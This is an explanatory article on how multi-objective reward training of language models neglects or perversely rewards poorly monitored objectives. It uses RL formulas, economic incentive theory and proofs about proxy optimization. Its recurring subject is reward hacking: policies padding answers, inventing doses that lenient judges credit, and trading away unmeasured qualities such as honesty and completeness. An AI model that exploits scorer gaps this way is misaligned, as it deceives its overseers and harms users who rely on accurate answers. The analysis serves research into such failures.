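# How multi-objective reward training treats objectives that are poorly monitored

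## Several objectives, one reward and uneven checking

Multi-objective reward training adjusts an AI model so that its output does well on several qualities at once. The developers of a chatbot, for example, want answers that are correct, complete, short, honest and safe. Software can instantly count words or compare a final number with an answer key, but it usually takes a doctor to tell whether a medical answer left out an important warning. Training uses a single score for each answer. The monitored objectives are the qualities that this score measures accurately and rewards. The unmonitored objectives are the qualities that people want but that the score omits, measures badly, weights lightly or checks rarely. The difference is a matter of degree. The question is when training on such a score improves the monitored objectives by worsening the unmonitored ones.

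### How reinforcement training works

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grade usually covers the whole response (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For example, a medical answer with a sound diagnosis and a wrong dose gets a single score, which the optimizer uses to adjust the probability of every word in the answer.

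The scorer can take several forms. One is a reward model, a language model that learns to score responses by training on pairs in which someone has marked the better one. Training assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

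A verifier decides whether a response meets a stated requirement. The South Korean company NAVER describes a simple one for a medical model in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). This verifier extracts the final answer, removes everything except letters and digits, and compares the result with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For diagnoses, a language model then rechecks the failed matches and accepts those that differ from the reference only in wording.

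Many questions have no reference answer, so developers score responses with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and a second model judge the responses against them. A verifier is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion. NAVER used both methods, matching answers for exam questions and diagnoses and using rubric judges for consultations.

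Most training of this kind also charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. The optimizer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this stage of training. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows when the policy favors text that the starting model would hardly ever have written, and $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty measures distance only. It contains no term for truth or safety, so it holds back useful changes along with harmful ones.

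A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two don't contribute to it. If all the responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation.

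In multi-objective training, therefore, even an objective with a perfect judge has no effect until some responses do better on it than others. If a rubric requires a warning about drug interactions and all 16 responses leave it out, the criterion lowers every reward equally and doesn't change how the responses compare.

### From many scores to one number

The scores on $m$ objectives form a vector, $s(x,y) = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$. Aggregation is the rule $R = f(s_1, \dots, s_m)$ that turns this vector into a single reward. When the rule is a formula, most often a weighted sum, it is usually called scalarization. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that research and write reports, using a weighted sum of scores for the rubric (0.5), format (0.2), citations (0.2) and use of search (0.1). Going from zero to full marks on format therefore raises the reward as much as a 0.4 increase in the rubric score.

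Objectives can also be combined without visible weights. Gunjal and colleagues tried having the judge read the whole rubric, weigh the criteria itself and give one rating from 1 to 10. This produced their best results, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted. With a reward model, people weigh the objectives implicitly at an earlier stage, when they compare responses.

Every way of combining several objectives into one reward loses information, because the optimizer receives only the total. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this loss as compression, in which responses of very different quality can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can both satisfy a flawed checker.

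### Four ways to monitor an objective poorly

The simplest way to treat a poorly monitored objective is to leave it out of the reward. NAVER's diagnosis training rewards the model for naming the right disease. A good doctor also lists the other diseases that could explain the symptoms, and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* acknowledges that a match with the reference does not establish that this list is complete. A policy that names the right disease but omits the alternatives still gets the full reward.

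In other cases, the reward includes the objective, but the judge scoring it makes errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical criteria. Agreement with the panel ranged from 92.6% of decisions for the best judge to 61.9% for the worst. Nearly all of the worst judge's errors were too lenient. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of decisions, and rejected one that the panel accepted in only 1.0%.

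The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates, so it is plausible that post-training can withstand many wrong scores, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues. Errors that always favor the same kind of answer steadily push the model toward it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased.

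Completeness is especially hard to judge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones, and compared their verdicts with those of clinicians. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the models reached 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one setting in which the reference labels came from a similar judge. The paper attributes this to omissions leaving no trace in the text, whereas a false statement can be caught by contradiction.

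These results come from a different task than the 92.6% agreement above, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether a response contained an item that the rubric named, and they compared models with other models. DeLucia and colleagues asked whether anything important was missing, and they used clinicians as the standard. When their judges had to write the checklist themselves first, AUC stayed at 0.50 to 0.51. A rubric therefore measures completeness only to the extent that its author thought of the right items.

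Giving an objective a small weight has a similar effect to judging it badly. Lambert reprints a prompt for writing rubrics that lists conciseness as "Optional". Gunjal and colleagues gave optional criteria a weight of 0.3, against 1.0 for essential and 0.7 for important ones. In a rubric with five essential items, four important items and one optional item on conciseness, the conciseness item is worth 3.7% of the reward. A rambling answer that meets one more essential criterion than a concise answer still scores well above it.

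GRPO's advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference counts fully when nothing else varies. If the responses tie on every other criterion and half of them are concise, the concise ones get an advantage of 1 and the rest get −1, however little weight conciseness has. A lightly weighted objective therefore loses influence mainly while the heavier ones still vary.

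Finally, a good check may cover only a few samples, usually because it is expensive. Lambert describes recipes that send a set of difficult cases to human labelers and have AI label most of the data. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts but used their panel of strong judges only to evaluate the policy, on a fixed set of 300 test prompts. Even when a rare check enters the reward, GRPO often has no checked responses to compare within a group. If doctors review one response in fifty, a group of 16 has a $0.98^{16}$, or about 72%, chance of containing no reviewed response.

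### Trade-offs, neglect and perverse reward

An objective can decline during training for reasons other than poor monitoring. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A careful doctor would make six points, including the maximum dose and the danger of combining the drug with blood thinners. People want the answer to be complete and correct, but also brief.

When a reward counts the six points accurately and penalizes length accurately, the policy eventually reaches a stage where it cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on the other, because six points take more words than three. The options at that stage form the Pareto front. If the answer gets longer there, it reflects a real trade-off between the objectives, made according to the weights the developers chose.

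HealthBench Professional, a test built from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, applies a length penalty of 0.0000294 points per character beyond 2,000, on a scale where full marks are 1. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several AI agents, reports a mean score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, which omitted required content, and 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty exceeded the points gained from the extra text. These figures compare finished answers, whereas *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) applied a length penalty during training. The penalty started at 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and cut the reward to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, and accuracy on the paper's main benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.91%.

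Without a length penalty, each extra paragraph gives the model another chance to make one of the six points without lowering its reward. Brevity is then neglected, meaning that it declines because it is unrewarded and competes with completeness, which is rewarded. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* shows signs of neglect. Longer responses tend to meet more criteria, and the ranking of models on one of its main tests changes after an adjustment for length. The team leaves the problem of keeping the gains in shorter answers to future work. A decline counts as neglect only if there is such competition. An unrewarded quality can hold steady, or even improve, when it draws on the same skill as a rewarded one. For example, a model that learns more pharmacology in order to make the six points may also get its unscored remarks right.

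Correctness can also decline through perverse reward, where the scorer rewards confident invention. For example, a judge might tick "states the maximum dose" whenever the answer contains any dose at all. The policy then earns nothing for expressing uncertainty about the figure and a full point for inventing one. Real judges make this sort of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that matching on the broad topic instead of the precise claim accounted for 21.1% of wrongly given credits, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on criteria whose required content is absent.

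The cases differ in how the reward would change if one quality of a response improved and the others stayed fixed. The reward would rise in a real trade-off, stay flat or barely move under neglect, and fall under perverse reward. The example shows perverse reward, because replacing the invented dose with an honest "check the packet" lowers the reward by a point.

The remedy depends on whether an objective is neglected or perversely rewarded. Neglect eases once the policy has little left to gain on the rewarded objectives, or when the neglected and rewarded objectives stop competing for the same words. With perverse reward, further training makes the decline worse until someone fixes the scorer. It is not possible to identify the cause from the decline alone. For example, answers may grow longer because of a trade-off or neglect, or because the judge prefers long answers, which would be perverse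 reward on the brevity objective.

### Goodhart's law and the kinds of evidence

Goodhart's law explains both neglect and perverse reward. According to this law, a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once someone starts aiming for a high score on it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the usual measures: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code.

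Researchers call the score that training maximizes the proxy reward. They estimate true quality with a more trusted score, the gold reward, which is not used in training. Typically both rise at first, then the gold reward peaks and falls while the proxy keeps rising. Training past that peak is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the model does improve on the measure, but the measure doesn't accurately reflect quality.

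Goodhart's law does not determine where the peak lies or which quality suffers. Economic models and mathematical proofs can show that a loss must follow from stated assumptions about what people want and what the scorer measures, but not that a given language model meets those assumptions.

Controlled experiments come closer to that, because comparing two training runs that differ only in their reward can show that the reward caused the difference in results. The weak point of these experiments is the gold reward, which is often another model. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference but "not ground truth". Its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders. Their main policy was also small, at 7 billion parameters.

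Deployed chatbots and coding agents show whether the problem reaches users and how widely. But companies change many things between versions and publish little about their rewards, so researchers usually have to infer the cause. Training runs without the expected decline deserve as much attention as those with it, because they show where the theory's assumptions stop holding.

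## Economic theory and proofs about unmeasured objectives

Economists studied the neglect of poorly measured objectives long before anyone trained a chatbot, because employers have the same problem. A school, for example, can easily test arithmetic but can hardly test curiosity. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what happens when such a school pays its teachers by test scores, and later proofs about AI systems borrow much of its model. The model's main prediction depends on whether teaching arithmetic and encouraging curiosity compete for the teacher's effort.

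### Paying for one task when two matter

An employer hires a worker who puts effort $t_1$ into one task and $t_2$ into another. The employer can measure only $t_1$, with random error, and pays a fixed salary plus a rate $\alpha$ for each measured unit. The worker's effort has a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, so the cost is lowest at some positive level of effort, and the employer needs incentive pay only for effort beyond that level.

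The worker adds effort to the paid task until the marginal cost of effort equals the extra pay it brings. Effort on the unpaid task depends on $C_{12}$, the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, a teacher who has drilled fractions all morning finds it more tiring to lead an open discussion as well. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, and work on one makes the other easier.

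Suppose a teacher on a flat salary puts 5 units of effort into tested skills and 5 into untested ones, and that moving away from this pattern costs

$$C = \tfrac12 (t_1-5)^2 + \tfrac12 (t_2-5)^2 + c\,(t_1-5)(t_2-5),$$

where $c$ is the cross-effect. The school then offers a bonus of 3 per unit of tested skills.

| Cross-effect $c$ | Tested skills | Untested skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 9 | 3 |
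| 0 (independent) | 8 | 5 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 9 | 7 |

The same bonus on the same test cuts the untested teaching by two units in the first case and raises it by two in the last. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the rate that serves the employer best:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises. The numerator is the value of a unit of tested skills minus the value of the untested skills it displaces. With $c=0.5$, each extra unit of tested skills displaces half a unit of untested skills. If both kinds are worth 2 and the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is 1 for substitutes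 and 3 for complements. If untested skills are worth 4 instead, the best rate for substitutes is zero, so a flat salary is better than any bonus even if the test is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why homeowners rarely put a bonus for finishing on time into a remodeling contract, although commercial builders often agree to one. A completion date is easy to check, but courtesy, good advice and attention to detail are hard to prove. Suppose the contractor has a single pool of attention and cares only about how much of it the job takes, not how it is divided. Under a fixed price, the contractor willingly works up to some limit and divides that time however the homeowner likes. Even a small bonus for punctuality makes a minute spent on speed worth more to the contractor than a minute spent on care, so all the attention goes to speed. If a careless job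 is worth nothing to the homeowner, the fixed price is best. This result depends on attention moving freely between tasks and on the unmeasured task being essential. Without these assumptions, the best contract usually has a weaker bonus instead of none.

The KL-penalized objective from the previous section has the same form as the teacher's problem, a reward minus a penalty that is smallest at the starting point. The starting model corresponds to the teacher on a flat salary. It already writes fairly complete and honest answers without any reward for them, and a reward that is equal for all responses does not change that behavior. Whether a developer should reward a measurable objective at all therefore depends partly on how much unmonitored quality the starting model could lose.

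Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose splitting the work, giving one employee the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the rest with steadier pay. A developer can do this with separable tasks, for instance by training one model to write code and another to review it. Splitting is harder when the objectives are the accuracy, completeness and brevity of a single answer, because all three depend on the same sentences.

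### Field tests in nursing homes and factories

In April 2002 the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. The scores covered only some aspects of care, but inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home and issue a citation for each one below the minimum standard, so researchers could also track what the scores left out. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that homes improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the inputs that go into quality, which suggests that they shifted existing effort toward the published aspects. Customers had begun to respond to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to make this shift.

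A companion paper by Lu, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, when the policy reached some states before others. The 1,035 nonprofit homes shifted their effort as much as the for-profit ones. Lu cautions that overall quality may not have fallen, because the published aspects may be the ones that matter most to residents' health. Some evaluations of the policy did not find that it affected quality.

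Nursing homes also respond to the timing of checks. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that homes react strongly to a central inspection on several core dimensions, but that nearly all of these responses drop as soon as it ends. Rare checks during training work differently if the policy can't predict which answers will be checked, because it then can't behave differently on the unchecked ones.

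Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) had more control over the incentives in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions at five firms in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packaged electronics or assembled parts of clocks. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter promising a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay. Without the workers' knowledge, inspectors checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

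Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The increase in defects is relative, so it may be less serious than it sounds. If 1% of units had been defective initially, the rate would have risen to about 1.7%, and the number of non-defective units per hour would still have risen by about 15%. Whether such a trade is bad depends on how much harm a defect does. A crooked label on an alarm clock does little harm, but one missing drug warning could outweigh many well-written answers.

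The bonus's effect also depended heavily on how workers were already paid. Those on flat hourly wages produced 29.0% more under the bonus, with a 97.0% higher defect rate. Those who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, and the change in their defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the piece-rate workers already being close to their limits, so that a further payment for quantity could shift little more of their effort. Factories were not randomly assigned to pay schemes, so other differences between them could contribute. If this explanation is right, the first round of training on a measured objective should do more damage to unmonitored ones than later rounds with the same reward.

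Earlier field studies had found weak trade-offs or none. Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India, for example, improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones. Hong and colleagues point out that in most of these studies the workers knew that someone could see the unrewarded quality, and they had long-term jobs to protect. An experiment in one of the same Fujian factories had found that a bonus for quantity caused no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see the quality. A policy in training has no job to protect, and if developers can see a quality but leave it out of the reward, what they see doesn't affect the policy's updates until they change the reward or stop the run.

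### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the employee with an optimizer that does only what it is rewarded for. In the paper's model, people value all $L$ attributes that describe the state of the world, $s$. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The optimizer maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

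Their Theorem 1 states that if the optimization settles at some state $s^*$, every ignored attribute is at its floor there. Suppose an ignored attribute $k$ is still above its floor at $s^*$. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, lowering $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ frees some resources, which can be used to increase a rewarded attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the optimization would not have settled at $s^*$. This argument holds even if the proxy is perfectly accurate about the attributes it includes.

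Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can be negative, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of the other two, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. One path along the limit looks like this:

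| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4, 6.4, 3, 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total value rises until the proxy reaches 10, returns to its starting level when the proxy reaches 12.8, and ends well below that level, so overoptimization occurs here even though the scorer is accurate.

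The final loss depends on the starting point. If the system had begun at 3 of everything, for a total of 12, the same final state of 14.1 would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome in Theorem 1 may not even be suboptimal, and their Theorem 2 gives the condition for guaranteed harm. For every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, optimizing any proxy that ignores an attribute eventually drives value below any given level, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for some proxies.

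Compactness rules out cases where an optimizer could trade one attribute for another forever without losing value. For example, suppose value is $s_1+s_2$ and the resource limit is $s_1+s_2 \le 10$. Then (110, −100) is worth as much as (5, 5). The guarantee needs something like diminishing returns, so that each further unit of the rewarded attribute adds less value and uses resources that would have been worth more elsewhere.

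Two of the theorem's requirements may fail for a language model. The first is the low floor. An answer can't be less complete than an empty page, so the loss of completeness in one answer is bounded, as in the recommendation example. A dangerous instruction can do much more harm than that. The second is a proxy that always rises with the rewarded attributes. The score on a ten-criterion rubric stops rising once the policy meets all ten, and after that, sacrificing an omitted quality, as in the proof's exchange of $\varepsilon$ for $\delta$, no longer raises the score.

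Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. One is to forbid changes to the ignored attributes, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The other is to revise the proxy as the state changes, always rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the value gained per unit of resources). In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and about 1/13 for the other two, so the designers chose the right pair to reward. At 5 of each, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop. The guarantee requires that the optimizer never reduces an ignored attribute for no gain, and that it moves slowly compared with the reviews. It also requires the designers to know the current levels of the ignored attributes well enough to rank their sensitivities,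 which is hard to do when an attribute was left out because nobody can measure it.

### Including every objective with the wrong weights

Putting every objective into the reward is one way to try to escape these theorems, but a proxy that contains every attribute can still weigh them against each other wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit something.

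Cross and colleagues prove that when the set of possible states is bounded, every point on the Pareto front maximizes some proxy that rises with every attribute, so optimizing such a proxy can lead to the worst point on the front. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One proxy that rises with both is maximized by serving as many meals as possible and abandoning satisfaction entirely.

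In the recommendation example, the worst points on the front have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, for a total of 10. Maximizing a weighted sum of all four attributes, with a weight of 3 on revenue and 1 on each of the others, gives a total of 17.3, a modest loss. If the weight on revenue is 10, the total falls to 12.8, which is worse than ignoring two attributes, and if it is 100, the total is 10.3. Adding a neglected objective to the reward with a very small weight can therefore leave people worse off than a balanced reward for fewer objectives.

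Another theorem in the same paper shows that a proxy can be accurate almost everywhere and still peak at the worst state. Such a proxy exists however small the share of states on which it may differ from human values. The proof constructs it by adding a thin spike to an otherwise accurate proxy. For a judge model, this means that a high rate of agreement with human values on ordinary responses doesn't limit how bad the response it scores highest could be. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They describe the spiked one as not particularly natural, and they don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

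### Effective weights and agents with many tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model directly to AI training. An agent divides a budget of effort among $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. People value quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation pays $r_i$ for it if it is among the measured ones. The agent behaves as if its weights were

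$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured},\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the reward, and the rest comes from having absorbed what people want. The main proposition is that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and that total value is below the best possible. This is because every unmeasured quality keeps only the fraction $1-\lambda$ of its proper weight, while every measured one keeps a larger fraction. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves toward the measured qualities.

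Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. A 50/50 split is ideal and gives a total value of $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. Now suppose the reward counts only the first quality, with a weight of 1. If half of the agent's motivation is the reward, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With square roots, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the split is 80/20 and the total value is 13.4. The unmeasured quality falls by 37%, from 7.1 to 4.5, but the total falls by only 5%. If nine-tenths of the motivation is the reward, the split is about 99/1 and the total falls to 10.9.

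Wang and Huang offer the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ as an index that developers could compute before deployment. They state that a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below. The example contradicts this, because the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets 80 units instead of 50. If its reward weight drops to 0.8, its index falls to 0.9, but it still gets 76 units. Under a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others', so the cutoff at 1 has no special meaning.

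Their second proposition concerns agents that use tools, such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one quality to check: whether the agent uses it correctly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A team with the budget for five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the covered share shrinks toward zero.

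Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must grow as well. This doesn't follow, because their first proposition proves that there is a loss but doesn't relate its size to the share of unmeasured qualities. Suppose the one unmeasured quality in the square-root example is replaced with 99 minor ones, each valued at 0.01. Now 99% of the qualities are unmeasured, but with half the motivation coming from the reward, the loss of value is about 0.1%, compared with 5% when there was a single important one. The argument about tools is a good reason to expect more unchecked behavior, but the resulting harm depends on how much the unchecked interactions matter. Wang and Huang suggest a suitable experiment, which is to give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

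They also argue that a single overall score can't help, because one number covers only one dimension. But if a judge accurately scored the sum of both qualities in the example, maximizing that single number would produce the ideal 50/50 split. Compressing many qualities into one score moves the optimum only when the score weighs them wrongly or misses some of them.

### What counts as effort for a language model

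Wang and Huang claim that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable. Their proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. They acknowledge that a shared cause, such as better reasoning that improves both accuracy and coherence, would weaken the distortion, but they argue that some would remain as long as the overlap is imperfect. This is plausible within their model, which has a fixed budget, but it is less clear that a language model has such a budget.

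A teacher who spends an hour on fractions can't spend it on discussion, but a language model can often increase its total computation by writing more words, since it does about the same amount for each word. Suppose that training in the square-root example also teaches the model to write answers four times as long, and that this raises the budget from 100 to 400. With an 80/20 split, the unmeasured quality gets 80 units, up from 50 before training. Its level rises from 7.1 to 8.9 even though its share of the budget falls from half to 20%. The proposition compares the trained agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget, so it can hold even if every quality improves over the starting model, in which case the unmeasured quality has not been neglected.

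At an 80/20 split, the budget has to grow 2.5 times to keep the unmeasured quality where it was. At 99/1, it has to grow about fifty times. Longer answers can therefore offset a mild bias toward the measured objective but hardly a strong one, and they sacrifice brevity. Once developers penalize length or limit the number of steps an agent may take, the budget is limited again, and using more of it for completeness, caution or explanation leaves less for the other two.

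Some qualities don't depend on effort in this sense. Admitting that one doesn't know a drug's maximum dose takes fewer words than inventing a figure and defending it, and agreeing with a mistaken user takes about as much text as correcting them. If honesty declines during training, a shortage of effort is therefore a poor explanation, and a reward that favors dishonesty is a more likely one. In one set of training experiments, described in a later section, sycophancy did not grow when it earned no reward.

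The KL-penalized objective allows a definition of competition that doesn't mention effort. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $q$ is any quality of the response, its average changes as the penalty weakens according to

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q, r).$$

An unmonitored quality thus declines only when the higher-scoring of the policy's current responses tend to have less of it. The two objectives are complements if the reward and the unmonitored quality have a positive covariance, and substitutes if it is negative. Developers could estimate the sign before training by having experts grade a sample of the starting model's answers for that quality and comparing the grades with the rewards.

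That estimate would be valid only near the start of training, because the covariance depends on the current policy. Ordinary medical answers that meet more rubric criteria may well be more careful too. After long training, all the answers meet the easy criteria, and the remaining score differences may come from padding or from claims that the judge wrongly accepts. The gold reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy falls to zero. Two objectives can therefore improve together early in a run and trade off later, which a fixed cross-effect like the one in the teacher example doesn't capture.

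### Choosing an agent that already values the unmeasured task

When one task is badly measured, Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken the incentive pay for the measured one, which gives up some of the benefit of measuring it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that an employer may do better by keeping that incentive strong and hiring someone who cares more about the badly measured task than the employer does.

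In one model, a manager divides resources between profits, which the firm measures well, and social impact, which it measures badly. The manager knows more than the owners about which is currently more productive, and incentives are useful because they make the manager act on this knowledge. But an incentive based on a bad measure leads the manager to improve the measure rather than the impact itself. The best contract therefore pays more for profits, which shifts resources away from impact. A manager who personally favors impact counteracts this shift.

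For example, suppose the owners want half of the resources to go to impact, the profit measure tracks real profits perfectly, the impact measure is unrelated to real impact, and all the model's standard deviations and adjustment costs are 1. Under the best contract for a manager who shares the owners' taste, only a third of the resources go to impact on average. The best manager to hire is one who would devote three-quarters to impact if left alone. With this manager, the firm can raise the incentive on profits from 0.33 to 0.375, and exactly half of the resources go to impact on average. Chaigneau and colleagues find that the advantage of a biased manager comes from the difference in how well the two goals are measured. An unbiased manager is best if the firm measures both goals equally badly, by a standard that also accounts for how much the manager's private knowledge matters.

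Wang and Huang's weights roughly indicate how strong the bias would have to be in an AI model. In the square-root example, when half of the motivation comes from the reward, effort returns to an even split if the agent values the unmeasured quality at 2 instead of 1. When nine-tenths of the motivation comes from the reward, the agent has to value that quality at 10. A developer could try to produce such a bias by training a model heavily on honesty or caution before rewarding it for correct answers. The right amount of this training depends on the later reward, and too much would make the model hedge or refuse when it should answer. Chaigneau and colleagues' main model also assumes that the firm can observe a candidate's preferences, whereas developers have to infer an AI model's preferences from its behavior.

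More fundamentally, the comparison with managers fails because reward training changes the policy itself, whereas pay in the economic model changes what a manager does but not the manager's tastes. A policy that starts with an extra inclination toward honesty can therefore lose it during the training that this inclination was meant to balance. A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point would preserve part of the inclination but also slow gains on the measured objective.

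## Adding objectives in a weighted sum

The most common aggregation rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_m s_m.$$

The weights set the exchange rates between the objectives. If correctness has a weight of 0.6 and completeness 0.3, a gain of 0.1 on correctness makes up for a loss of 0.2 on completeness. As Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, developers who use a weighted sum have to specify how gains on one requirement compensate for losses on another. A developer who thinks nothing can make up for a missing drug warning has to give the warning more weight than all the other criteria combined.

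The spread of the scores matters as much as the weights. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. If two rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one large-scale reward supplies 91% of the total's variance. Adding a reward with a large spread therefore weakens the influence of the rewards already in the sum. OpenAI suspected that a new reward had weakened an older one in its GPT-4o update (covered in a later section).

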